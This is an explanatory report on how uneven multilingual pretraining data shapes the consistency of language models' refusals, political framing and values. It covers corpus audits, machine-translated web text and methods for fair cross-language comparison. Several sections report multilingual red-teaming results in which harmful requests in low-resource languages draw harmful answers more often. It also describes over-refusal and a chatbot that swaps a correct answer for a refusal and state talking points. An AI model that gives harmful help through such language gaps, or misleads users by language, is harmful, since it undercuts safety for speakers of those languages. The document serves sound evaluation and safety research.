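# Uneven pretraining data across languages and the consistency of a model's values

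## What uneven data and value consistency mean

A large language model learns to write by predicting text, most of which comes from the web. English dominates this text. Most other languages supply far less, often of poorer quality or from a narrow set of publishers. Yet people ask the same model questions in dozens of languages. Value consistency is the degree to which a model refuses the same requests, frames issues the same way and reaches the same judgments in every language. Researchers want to know how much of the inconsistency they see comes from the uneven training data.

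*The Language You Ask In* (Smirnov, 2026) reports a small experiment that illustrates such an inconsistency. Smirnov gave ChatGPT 5.2 a May 2019 document in which Ukrainian NGOs, think tanks and activists set "red lines" for the newly inaugurated president, Volodymyr Zelensky. He asked for one analysis in Russian and another in Ukrainian, using prompts with the same meaning. Both answers had the facts right, including Zelensky's 73% of the vote and the absence of trade unions among the signatories, but their interpretations differed. The Russian answer described the signatories as a "quasi-elite" and their text as a manifesto that limited the sovereignty of an elected government. The Ukrainian answer described a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" exercising a normal check on power.

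Smirnov thinks the contrast most likely comes from differences in who writes the text in each language. Russian state media and outlets close to them produce much of the Russian text about Ukrainian civil society, while reform-minded media and the NGOs themselves produce much of the Ukrainian text. But the people who rated the model's Russian answers in later training may also have had different political views from those who rated its Ukrainian answers, or the model may have been adapting its vocabulary to its readers, which some would consider helpful. Chance could also explain part of the contrast, since Smirnov held only one conversation in each language and a model's answers vary from run to run.

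### From web page to assistant

These causes take effect at different points in a model's training. Most open training collections begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) turned 96 of its snapshots, from 2013 to 2024, into a collection covering more than 1,000 languages. After they dropped addresses on a blocklist of adult sites and extracted the text from the remaining pages, about 40% of the documents were in English. A language whose speakers publish little online is already underrepresented at this step, however many speakers it has. According to Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, easily available data covers only around 1,500 of some 7,000 living languages. A language with little usable digital text is usually called a low-resource language.

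Next comes language identification, the automatic labelling that sorts a crawl into languages. A small, fast classifier looks at short runs of characters and returns a label with a confidence score, and the pipeline discards documents that score too low. Penedo and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each language, from the distribution X of its scores:

threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median(X) − σ(X)}}

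The cut-off is one standard deviation (σ) below the median score, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. At this step, a low-resource language can end up with more misclassified pages than real ones, because even a low error rate on a much larger language produces many errors. If a classifier mistakes one page in a thousand of a language with 100 million pages for a smaller relative with 10,000, the smaller language's corpus will contain 100,000 misclassified pages alongside its own 10,000. Penedo and colleagues report that in real cases, pages from the larger relative sometimes make up more than 90% of such a corpus.

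Quality filters then remove documents that look like junk, such as those that repeat themselves or contain too few of the language's most common words. Rules tuned on English work poorly on other languages, since Chinese words have fewer characters on average and German words have more. Penedo and colleagues adapted the rules to each language, largely with statistics from its Wikipedia, but some of the reference texts contained so much English that English words appeared in the lists of common words. Filters against toxic text often rely on lists of sites or words, and these lists are probably shorter for low-resource languages.

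Deduplication keeps one document from each cluster of near-identical ones. If most of a language's web text is the same few documents copied from site to site, little remains. Still, this step may be fairer than the others, because Penedo and colleagues found no link between how much text a language had and how much deduplication helped it.

The remaining text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same sentence can take several times as many tokens in a low-resource language as in a high-resource one, so each unit of meaning takes more computation. The developer also decides how much of each language to include. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that English made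 up 50% of the text for EuroLLM, an open model built for European languages, during the first nine tenths of training and 32.5% during the last tenth. Spanish and French made up around 6% each, and Estonian and Finnish around 1%. That is a generous multilingual share by general standards. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) puts the multilingual share at 5% for Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model from the chip maker NVIDIA. TildeOpen's developers set out to even the balance, but about a fifth of its text was still English.

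Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer or decline questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example conversations and rankings that mark some answers as better than others. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model what to refuse. Peppin and colleagues write that the example conversations are almost entirely in English, so a model may see few or no refusals in a low-resource language. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model of the same name, describes an exception, a post-training mix that is 34% multilingual and a further 23% regional. Its dedicated set for African languages, though, holds only 7,339 of the 4.2 million examples.

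### Scarcity, noise and one-sidedness

"Uneven data" can mean that a language has too little text, that its text is of poor quality, or that its text is one-sided. These problems have different remedies, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

Scarcity is the easiest form of unevenness to measure. In FineWeb2, only 203 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script contain at least 10,000 documents. A model trained on so little data in a language may misunderstand a question before its values can affect the answer.

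Noise is text that inflates the amount of data counted for a language without helping a model learn it, such as pages in the wrong language, menus and other boilerplate, and machine translation. Bergmanis and colleagues found low-quality machine-translated material when they looked through the 300 most frequent web domains for each of their languages. Machine translation is a particular concern in a study of values because a page translated from English may keep the outlook of its original author. A model trained on many such pages could look consistent across languages merely because its training text in other languages repeats the views of English-language writers.

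A language's data is one-sided when it has too few independent sources, which can happen even when clean text is plentiful. The problem affects small languages. Penedo and colleagues found that 70% of their language-script pairs drew more than half their documents from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. It also affects large languages such as Chinese. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* that the government adds its own text to the web and censors its critics. More crawling helps against scarcity and better filters help against noise, but neither does much against one-sidedness, because well-edited text from a single source will pass every quality filter.

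### Refusals, political framing and value judgments

A refusal is the easiest outcome to recognise. A model either refuses a request or helps with it, though in a language it handles poorly it may give an irrelevant reply instead. It is inconsistent if it helps with a harmful request in one language but refuses it in another, or if it refuses a harmless request in only some languages. Researchers call refusing harmless requests over-refusal.

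Political framing is how an answer describes and evaluates actors, institutions and events when the facts are not in dispute. Smirnov's two analyses differ in their framing. Researchers also study models' politics with questionnaires, in which a model agrees or disagrees with a list of statements. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) counts a model as having a political opinion only if it favours the left or right side of an issue systematically and robustly, which rules out a leaning that vanishes when someone rewords the question.

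Moral and value judgments cover statements in a model's output about what is right, wrong or important, and the priorities that show in ordinary advice. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, places conversations on scales such as warmth to rigor. Someone who asks for feedback on a business plan may get mostly encouragement in one language and mostly objections in another, so the language they use could change how good they think the plan is.

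Full consistency may not be the right goal for all three outcomes. There seems to be no good reason for instructions for a weapon to be easier to get in one language than in another. But tone may reasonably vary, since languages differ in their conversational norms, and both Anthropic and Smirnov leave open how much variation is desirable.

### Why attitudes cross between languages, and why only partly

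Research on the internal workings of models suggests that a model converts the words of a question into representations of concepts that its languages largely share, processes those representations, and converts the result into words of the output language. If the model instead kept a separate store of opinions for each language, uneven text would lead fairly directly to uneven values.

Körner and colleagues tested this by changing a model's internal activity while it translated. In their example, the model first translates the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, and the researchers average its internal activity at that word over the pairs. The model then has to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, and partway through, the researchers overwrite its activity with the average for "mill". If the model writes "moulin",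 French for "mill", the average must have carried the concept without being tied to any of the languages it came from. They did this with 256 pairs of concepts at 26 points in EuroLLM's pretraining, with output in English, Russian and Chinese. For most language pairs, the model produced the implanted word at least as accurately as it normally translated that word, and it did so from early in training. How well a language connected to the shared space depended on how much of the training text was in that language.

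An attitude attached to such a shared concept would carry over between languages, so criticism of a policy in English text would affect the model's answers about that policy in Finnish. But Körner and colleagues used only nouns, and words like "mill" and "skirt" are easy cases. A shared representation of a mill does not guarantee a shared view of abortion. Matching answers in two languages don't prove that the model has a single opinion either, because two separate opinions can agree by coincidence. Weeber and colleagues devised a more direct test, which is to train a model towards the left or the right with English material only and then question it in German, French, Spanish and Italian. The opinions are separate if only the English answers change, and closer to a single opinion if the answers change in every language.

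The transfer is likely to be partial. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that how closely two languages align inside a model depends on how similar they are, how many tokens they share and what signal the training provides. Shared concepts also keep traces of the languages that formed them. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares 40 small matched models, some trained on English alone and others on English and a second language. It gives the example of "wedding dress", which a bilingual model may place at a different point between red and white than an English-only model does. In all 32 comparisons, English concepts differed more between bilingual and English-only models than between English-only models that differed only in their random starting point. So a second language can alter what a model does in English, as well as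 the reverse.

This makes a model's attitudes in a low-resource language difficult to predict. The model has seen little text in the language that could teach it different attitudes, so it may fall back on those it learned in English. But the same lack of text weakens the language's connection to the shared space, so the English attitudes may transfer in distorted form or not at all.

### Rival explanations

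When a model answers differently in two languages, the pretraining text is only one possible cause. If it is the cause, the base model should already show some difference, and continued pretraining (further pretraining of an existing model on chosen text) should be able to widen or narrow that difference.

Safety training mostly in English would leave another pattern. The base models would behave much alike in both languages, and the gap would appear in post-training, as the model learned to refuse in English and only partly applied this in the other language. Raters whose politics differ by language could also introduce a gap at this stage, as could a developer's deliberate controls. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports a test by the research project Policy Genome in which Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, refused questions in English and mostly repeated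 Kremlin lines in Russian. When the researchers asked it in English whether the Bucha massacre was a hoax, Alice began with a correct answer and then replaced it with a statement that it could not respond. A shortage of English text cannot explain this, because the system had already produced the right answer. Some control on its output very probably removed it.

Outsiders rarely see a commercial model's training data, and even Anthropic, which has access to Claude's, writes that it does not yet know which properties of the data drive the differences it measured. The company suggests that both the quantity and the composition of the text may matter, and that training for consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data.

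The remaining possible explanation is measurement error. A translated question may not have quite the same meaning, and neither may the answer "yes". *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) points out that in some languages and constructions "yes" affirms the state of affairs, while in others it agrees with the wording of the question. In reply to "Is lying not wrong?", a Japanese "yes" normally means that lying is not wrong, whereas many English speakers would say "yes" to mean that it is. An evaluator who interprets every "yes" the same way will record opposite moral views when the underlying view is the same.

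A gap between languages that a questionnaire finds with one prompt may not hold with another. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the gaps between English, Spanish and French changed when the prompt gave the model an Argentine political identity. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) treats the language of a political test as a factor in the measurement and does not treat shifts between languages as proof of culturally adapted reasoning. Free-form answers avoid a questionnaire's fixed options, but evaluators often use another language model, called an LLM judge, to grade them. Peppin and colleagues warn that such judges are probably less reliable in low-resource languages, so a gap there may partly reflect the judge's weak grasp of the language.

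## Auditing the training text of each language

The first step in checking whether a language's training text is behind a model's answers is to read some of it, because the size of a corpus (the body of text for one language) can be very misleading. While building FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues ended up with two terabytes of text labelled as Dagbani, a Niger–Congo language with about a million native speakers and little presence on the web. That was more than the 1.32 terabytes of Spanish in the finished collection. When they looked at the text, they found that most of it was English and German. Their common-word filter had missed this because its Dagbani list contained many English words from untranslated Wikipedia articles. After they cleaned the Wikipedia text and rebuilt the list, the filter removed more than 99% of the data.

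Errors on large languages can swamp a small one even when the classifier is very accurate. The share of a corpus that is really in its language is

precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

where x is the language's true share of the crawl, r is the share of its pages that the classifier recognises, and f is the share of all other pages that the classifier wrongly assigns to it. Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024), in *GlotCC*, report an average f of three in a million for GlotLID, the classifier behind FineWeb2, on their own test set. That sounds negligible. But if a language supplies one page in a million, then even with perfect recognition the precision is 1/(1 + 3), and three quarters of its corpus is in some other language.

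### Drawing and labelling a sample

Most audits follow a design by Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*. They drew 100 random lines from each corpus and gave each line one label: correct sentence, correct but very short phrase, correct boilerplate, wrong language, or not language. They added a label for wrong translations in corpora of sentence pairs, which developers use to train translation systems.

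Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, reused these labels for Lombard, a language of northern Italy. In their examples, "Balla de fen" (hay bale) is correct but short, and a caption that credits a picture of stations to a website is boilerplate. A pair that matches the Lombard word "perodegh" with the name "Dorothy Garrod" is a wrong translation. Their annotator is a native speaker of Brescian, an eastern variety, and the labels had no category for a sentence that is almost right but in another dialect, a problem Kreutzer and colleagues had also met.

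Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers who knew roughly 70 languages between them. For other languages, the volunteers made educated guesses using dictionaries and web searches. To test these guesses, the researchers had non-speakers relabel some samples that proficient speakers had already labelled. On one noisy collection, the two groups agreed 79% of the time on whether a line was correct and 66% of the time on the exact label. So non-speakers can spot a corpus full of menus or text in the wrong language, often in minutes, but they are much less useful for finer distinctions.

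The original labels don't cover machine translation. Kreutzer and colleagues wrote that they had no category for text that is in the right language but unnatural, and that they had not estimated how much of the text was machine-generated. An auditor who cares about values should add a label for suspected machine translation and have native speakers apply it.

An auditor can also list the corpus's most frequent web domains without knowing the language. The list shows whether the text comes from hundreds of publishers or only a few, which is hard to tell from 100 isolated lines.

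### The margin of error

If a share p of a random sample of n documents is usable, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 50 documents in a sample of 100 are usable, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.098, or about ten points either way. The true share could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. To halve the margin, the auditor needs four times as many documents. The margin for a sample of 100 is about the same whether the corpus has 26,000 documents or 26 million.

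The formula is unreliable when the sample share is 0% or 100%, because it then gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, works better in these cases. If none of 100 sampled documents is usable, the interval's upper limit for the true share is 3.7%. If all of 20 sampled documents are in the right language, its lower limit is 84%.

These margins cover only random sampling error. They don't account for raters' mistakes or for bias from samples chosen for convenience. Counting documents also understates the influence of unusually long ones, because a model learns from tokens.

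### The 2021 audit and what has improved since

Kreutzer and colleagues audited samples from 205 corpora in five public collections. Fifteen samples had no correct lines, and in 87 fewer than half the lines were correct. Many of the worst corpora consisted of sentence pairs, where a line also fails if the translation is wrong. The two single-language collections, OSCAR and mC4, are closer to what language models learn from. Of their 99 audited corpora, 20 were less than half correct and seven had no correct lines. The researchers deliberately focused on the smallest corpora, so these rates don't apply to languages in general.

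Much of the mC4 text labeled as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, was actually Kinyarwanda, which is spoken mainly in Rwanda. Much of the text labeled as Hawaiian was Twi, from Ghana. If a model trained on mC4 expressed unusual values in Shona, it would be a mistake to attribute them to what Shona speakers write.

Such problems had gone largely unreported because overall quality looked fine. In mC4, 72% of lines were correct when every language was weighted equally, but 93% were correct when languages were weighted by size. More than 63% of mC4's sentences came from its eight largest languages, whose text was nearly perfect.

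Kreutzer and colleagues filtered the noisy corpora from CCAligned, a collection of sentence pairs, with a stronger language classifier. For Lingala, the filter raised the share of sentences in the right language from 8% to 80%, but it also discarded half of the good sentences and cut the corpus from 22,000 sentences to 3,000.

These problems affected older collections, and later ones fixed some of them. The classifier behind mC4 could identify 107 languages and the one behind OSCAR 176, so text in any other language was either dropped or labeled as a similar-looking one. GlotLID has more than 2,000 labels. Kargaran and colleagues also gave it labels for scripts it does not support and for common kinds of junk, such as badly converted PDFs and text with a space between every letter, so that this material is no longer labeled as a real language.

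They then used GlotLID to build GlotCC, a corpus covering 1,275 combinations of language and script, and checked up to 20 pages in each of 653 languages. With each language weighted equally, an average of 93% of pages were in the right language, and the median was 100%. This is a large improvement on 2021, but the check was lenient. The researchers had few native speakers, so they mostly relied on clues such as the web address, a language code in the page's source, a country flag or a contact address. They also left out the languages they could not identify, which were probably among the harder cases. They checked only whether each page was in the right language, while a line in the 2021 audit also had to be real text.

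Native speakers found much lower shares of text in the right language for three languages in FineWeb2. For each language, Penedo and colleagues had speakers label 2,000 random documents, enough to keep the margin of error to about two percentage points at most. They compared the text before and after a filter that looks for words distinctive of the language. The filter raised the share in the right language from 69% to 95% for Bavarian, from 2% to 27% for Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, and from 1.8% to 4.1% for Moroccan Arabic. These are not typical cases, since Gilaki was among the most contaminated languages in the collection. If the audited share holds for the finished collection, only about 100,000 of the 2.4 million documents that FineWeb2 lists as Moroccan Arabic are in that language. The rest are presumably in other varieties of Arabic, which a country flag on the page would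 not have shown.

Even well-maintained collections can contain faults that a simple script would find. A research consortium released a "cleaned" edition of the second version of HPLT, its large multilingual collection. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that 17% of the Somali documents in that edition were exact duplicates and 56% had repairable encoding errors, where software had decoded characters using the wrong scheme. In *HPLT 3.0* (2025), the consortium calls judging the quality of so much text in hundreds of languages "an impossible proposition". It now publishes a report and samples for each language so that users can check the quality.

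### Clean text from very few sources

Only 1,226 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script pairs have more than 100 documents. To find out where the text of the small languages came from, Penedo and colleagues counted the documents from each web domain, averaged these frequencies across languages, and identified by hand which of the most common domains were Bible or Wikipedia sites. They found that 70% of the pairs get more than half their documents from such sites. Most of this text comes from the Bible, and many of the small corpora contain almost nothing else.

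GlotCC has a similar pattern, with Wikipedia more prominent in the middle of the range. Among languages with 100 to 10,000 documents, more than a quarter of the documents come from Wikipedia. Among languages with fewer than 100, over 40% come from religious sites. Kargaran and colleagues built their list of religious sites mainly from popular Christian ones, so it probably misses other religious text. Some of the listed sites also carry secular material.

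Part of this one-sidedness may come from the tools that identify languages. For many small languages, the only clean text available for training a classifier is a Bible translation, which Penedo and colleagues give as one reason for the narrow range of sources. A classifier that has seen a language only in scripture may well fail to recognise it in a forum post, and the pipeline would then discard the post. The speakers may therefore be writing about many more subjects than the corpus includes.

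### Letting AI agents look for the problems

Hand audits are slow, and each one describes a corpus at a single moment. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had an AI agent audit the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which contains 26.5 million documents. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, could count, search and sample documents but not change them, and it could read at most 300 per run. Its instructions named no particular defect. For each problem it found, it had to write a rule that selects the affected documents, so that anyone could rerun it on a later version of the corpus.

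Three runs, at under $3 each, produced seven findings about four kinds of problem. The largest was a machine-generated content farm of 1.4 million documents on free hosting sites. It made up 5.3% of the documents but 12.3% of the words, because its pages were long. It was almost absent before 2022 and reached 38.7% of one crawl in 2023. FineWeb2's filters let it through because the pages were in Slovak and were not near-copies of one another. The agent also found pornographic spam and some Czech text labelled as Slovak.

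A native speaker then labelled 255 documents without knowing which rule had selected them. The labels supported six of the seven findings, with 53% to 100% of the selected documents defective, compared with 8% of a random control sample. For the content farm, 14 of 19 documents were defective (interval 51% to 88%).

The finding that failed was about pages the agent had described as a farm of machine translations. The speaker judged only one of 14 to be defective. But a document counted as defective only if it was not Slovak or was unusable, so readable machine translation would have passed. The labels therefore cast doubt on the claim that these pages are junk, but don't show whether a machine translated them.

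The agents also missed some problems. Šuppa and colleagues had the same model read 300 documents chosen by simple rules, such as those where the language classifier was least confident. It found a second pornographic farm and an advertising widget embedded in pages across unrelated sites. None of the three agent runs had reported either one. The best simple rule led to four confirmed findings for $1.03, while no agent run had more than three. It is unknown how many problems both methods missed. The agents' main advantage was that they gave an exact count over the whole corpus for each finding and explained why the filters had failed. The full set of rules now runs over all 26.5 million documents in under a second.

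### How much of the web is machine translation

Because machine translation can pass for ordinary text, *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal et al., 2024) looks for it indirectly. The paper starts from an existing collection of sentence pairs in 90 languages. The collection's compilers had automatically matched sentences that appeared to be translations of each other, using web crawls made between December 2017 and February 2020.

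Thompson and colleagues merged translation pairs that shared a sentence. If "hello" is paired with Spanish "hola" in one place and with Portuguese "olá" in another, all three go into one group. This gave them 6.4 billion sentences in 2.2 billion groups. They then sorted the groups by the number of languages in each, reasoning that people rarely pay human translators to put the same sentence into eight or more languages, while machine translation is almost free.

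A model trained on human ratings of translations scored the quality of a million sentence pairs in each of eight language directions. Professional linguists also sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic.

| Languages in the group | Share of all sentences | Average quality score | "Conversation and opinion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 33.3% |
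| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 40.1% |

Translation quality fell steadily in all eight directions as the number of languages a sentence appeared in rose, as one would expect if machines had produced more of the translations. Small languages depended most on sentences that appeared in many languages. The average sentence appeared in 4.0 languages for the ten languages with the most data, compared with 8.6 for the ten with the least.

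Among topics, "conversation and opinion" also rose from 22.5% to 40.1%, while news, business and law declined. Thompson and colleagues searched the web for 100 of these widely translated sentences and found that the vast majority came from low-effort articles, such as ones offering six tips for new boat owners or advice on being taken seriously at work. The English showed no signs of being a translation. They concluded that someone had probably written the articles in English to earn advertising money, then machine-translated them into many languages to earn more.

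The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. The quality scores come only from English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, where the scoring model is most reliable, so the claim about small languages is an extrapolation. For the 36 smallest of the 90 languages, the researchers could not work out what share of all web text has a translation. Common Crawl also follows links from a page to its translated versions, which may inflate the numbers. The crawls are also old, and translation software has improved so much since 2020 that the fall in quality may no longer be a good sign of machine output. The Slovak content farm shows that text generated directly in a language is now a problem too. Languages that translation systems don't support should be largely free of this material.

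Translated articles like these could carry English attitudes into other languages' training text. Advice on how to succeed at work or decide to be happy is full of assumptions about what matters in life, and a model could learn them from text that counts as, say, Swahili. This is only a hypothesis, since Thompson and colleagues did not train a model on the text. Sentences of five to ten words may also be too bland to teach a model much about values.

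### Does cleaner text make a better model?

The best direct test of whether noisy text harms a model found surprisingly little damage. Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022), in *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?*, built a Basque corpus called EusCrawl from 33 hand-picked websites, mostly local and national news. They compared it with the Basque parts of mC4 and CC100, both filtered from Common Crawl. Native speakers rated 100 documents from each corpus without knowing the source, and judged 66% of EusCrawl to be of high quality, against less than 33% of each of the other two. With margins of error of about nine points, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

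The researchers then trained the same kind of model on each corpus and tested it on five tasks, including sorting texts by topic, recognising names and answering questions. The average scores were 66.5 for EusCrawl, 67.2 for mC4 and 67.9 for CC100. Doubling the share of good documents made no visible difference. A model trained only on the Basque Wikipedia scored 58.9, although its text was clean. Wikipedia covers a narrower range of subjects and is much smaller, at 66 million tokens against 423 million for EusCrawl, so it is unclear whether the narrower range or the smaller size lowered the score.

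EusCrawl is mostly news, and it compared least favourably with rival corpora on tasks that used tweets, such as telling whether the writer supports or opposes vaccines. This suggests that variety in the training text matters. Artetxe and colleagues concluded that larger and more varied collections would probably help small languages more than cleaner ones.

Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit with a translation model's scores in 21 languages. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct lines and 0.66 with the amount of data. The correlation was highest, at 0.73, for the product of the two, which estimates the number of good sentences. These results suggest that noise does harm mainly by leaving less real text than the document count implies.

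Neither study measured refusals, political framing or values. The Basque models were small and classified text or picked out answers rather than writing text, and Artetxe and colleagues expect that the quality of the training text could matter more for writing. Testing whether a model recognises someone else's opinion of vaccines also does not show what opinion it would express.

### What a noise audit cannot show about values

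Checking whether text is fluent, complete and in the right language does not reveal the opinions in it. The Basque raters approved of most of EusCrawl, but their ratings did not cover the editorial line of its newspapers, which a model trained on them might well adopt.

Auditing for values would require different labels, such as who published a text, which positions it takes and on whose behalf. A list of domains is a start, but it misses government text that commercial outlets reprint, so measuring the share of state media requires a separate method. Auditors cannot learn from any sample what censors removed before the crawl, or what speakers of a language think but seldom put online.

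Researchers could list every opinion in a corpus and still not know which of them a model adopts. The model also learns from its other languages and from post-training, and either could outweigh a small corpus. To find out, researchers have to ask the model the same questions in each language and compare the answers.

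## Building a fair comparison between languages

Parallel prompts are the same questions put to a model in several languages. A mistake in translating the prompts or grading the answers can look like a difference in the model's values.

### Translating the questions

Machine translation is cheap but makes mistakes, and human translators make them too. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had native speakers check the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests that is supposed to be natively translated. Of the 945 translations, 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had notable problems, a total of 11%. "Hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and "roofie a drink" had become "steal a drink". If a model explains how to warm a car, a grader working from the English original may record a failure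 to refuse, even though the answer is harmless.

Such errors seem to have little effect on averages. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages. For each prompt in each language, they estimated how much harder it was to handle safely than expected from its difficulty in English and the language's general difficulty. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps, but it mattered more among the largest ones, where six of the top 50 involved severe mistranslations. An evaluator who picks out the most striking examples of inconsistency should therefore have a native speaker check them first.

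### Literal or localised prompts

An accurate translation can still be a poor test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety bodies in ten languages. It concludes that literal translation is not enough, partly because English names left in a prompt turn it into mixed-language text. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 prompts that had perfect translations but extreme gaps. In 12, the speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a mention of the FBI or an American racial slur.

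The alternative is a localised prompt, rewritten with the people, places and institutions of the language's speakers. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes both literal and localised prompts for seven African languages. One literal prompt asks for a guide to cheating in online exams, while its localised version asks how schools cheat in two named Ugandan exams. The localised version is more specific, so it may be easier or harder to refuse for reasons unrelated to language. Comparing the two versions can therefore be misleading, as the figures for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, show. Each figure is the share of 100 harmful requests that got a harmful answer, according to an LLM judge.

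| Language | Literal prompts | Localised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 23% |
| Swahili | 9% | 24% |
| Yoruba | 20% | 40% |

Comparing literal English prompts with localised Swahili ones would give a gap of 21 points, almost all of it due to localising the prompts. When both languages use the same kind of prompt, the gap is six points for one kind and one point for the other, and with 100 prompts either could be due to chance. Between English and Yoruba, a gap of 17 points remains with both kinds. A fair comparison needs an English version of every localised prompt, so that both languages are tested on the same kind.

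### Refusing and failing to understand

For harmful requests, two measures keep harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant replies apart:

harmful rate = harmful answers / (harmful answers + refusals)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant replies / all replies

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) reported a harmful rate of 32% and a following rate of 76% for GPT-4 in Hausa. This means that out of 100 requests, 24 got irrelevant replies, and the other 76 got about 24 harmful answers and 52 refusals.

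The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant replies because they can make a model that does not understand a request look safe. Suppose GPT-4 had understood Hausa much less well, so that its following rate had been 25% but its harmful rate had stayed the same. Only 8 of the 100 replies would have been harmful, and an evaluator who divided by all requests would have rated the model three times as safe.

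Something like this happened in TukaBench. For six of the languages, three native speakers labelled the replies of five models to the same 50 harmful requests, and Akinode and colleagues took the majority label. They call a reply "deflected" if it neither refuses nor substantially helps. The harmful rates below come from applying the formula above to their labels. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1, as a judge, chose the same label as the human majority.

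| Language | Harmful, share of all replies | Deflected | Harmful rate | Judge agrees with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29% | 9% | 32% | 80% |
| Hausa | 48% | 10% | 53% | 70% |
| Chichewa | 42% | 22% | 53% | 66% |
| Yoruba | 34% | 39% | 56% | 61% |
| Igbo | 22% | 51% | 45% | 58% |
| Amharic | 22% | 63% | 59% | 57% |

Harmful answers were rarest in Amharic as a share of all replies, but most common there as a share of on-topic replies. The on-topic rate for Amharic is uncertain because it is based on only 92 replies, which gives it a margin of error of at least ten points. Those replies may also be unusual, because they cover only the requests that the models interpreted correctly.

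Models sometimes deflect requests they understand. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the harmful requests in English, which it surely understood, so changing the subject may be its way of declining. Harmless requests help to distinguish declining from poor comprehension. GPT-4o deflected 13% of these in English, 15% in Swahili and 40% in Yoruba, and the extra deflections in Yoruba probably come from poor comprehension.

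Incomprehension sometimes has little effect on a comparison. Zhang and colleagues checked for it in the Grok models, which gave harmful answers more often in English than in low-resource languages. They found it in only 2.2% of the replies, and correcting for it changed the results by less than a point.

### Who grades the replies

Native speakers are the natural graders, but they are slow and hard to recruit in many languages. Some researchers translate the replies back into English and grade the translations, as Shen and colleagues did with GPT-4 as the judge. This lets the judge work in its best language but adds the translator's errors to the model's. A translator may turn garbled text into fluent instructions, or usable instructions into nonsense. Grading in the original language avoids translation errors but requires a judge that understands the language well.

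The table above suggests that judges do worst where models do worst. Newer judges are only a little better. Averaged over the six languages, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human majority on 65% of replies, Claude Opus 5 on 68% and Gemini 3.5 on 70%. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and two human graders agreed on 93% to 97% of replies. But the study used only two labels, safe and unsafe, and for most of the languages the human graders relied on Google Translate.

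Some replies do not fit a simple label. In several languages, Vij and colleagues found replies that opened with a warning but then gave partial harmful instructions. Where the human and the judge disagreed, the researchers used the human's label.

A judge that made the same mistakes in every language would do limited damage to a comparison, but judges' mistakes vary by language. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later joint test in which models carried out tasks with software tools. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

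The effect on a measured rate is easy to work out. If h is the true share of harmful replies, s is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f is the share of other replies that it wrongly calls harmful, then

measured share = h·s + (1 − h)·f

Suppose 20% of a model's replies are harmful in each of two languages, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies in both. If the judge catches 95% of harmful replies in the first language and 70% in the second, it will report harmful rates of 20.6% and 15.6%. The model will look five points safer in the second language only because the judge misses more harmful replies there. To correct for this, an evaluator can have native speakers label a random sample of replies in each language, use the labels to estimate how often the judge makes each kind of error, and then calculate the true harmful rate from the reported one.

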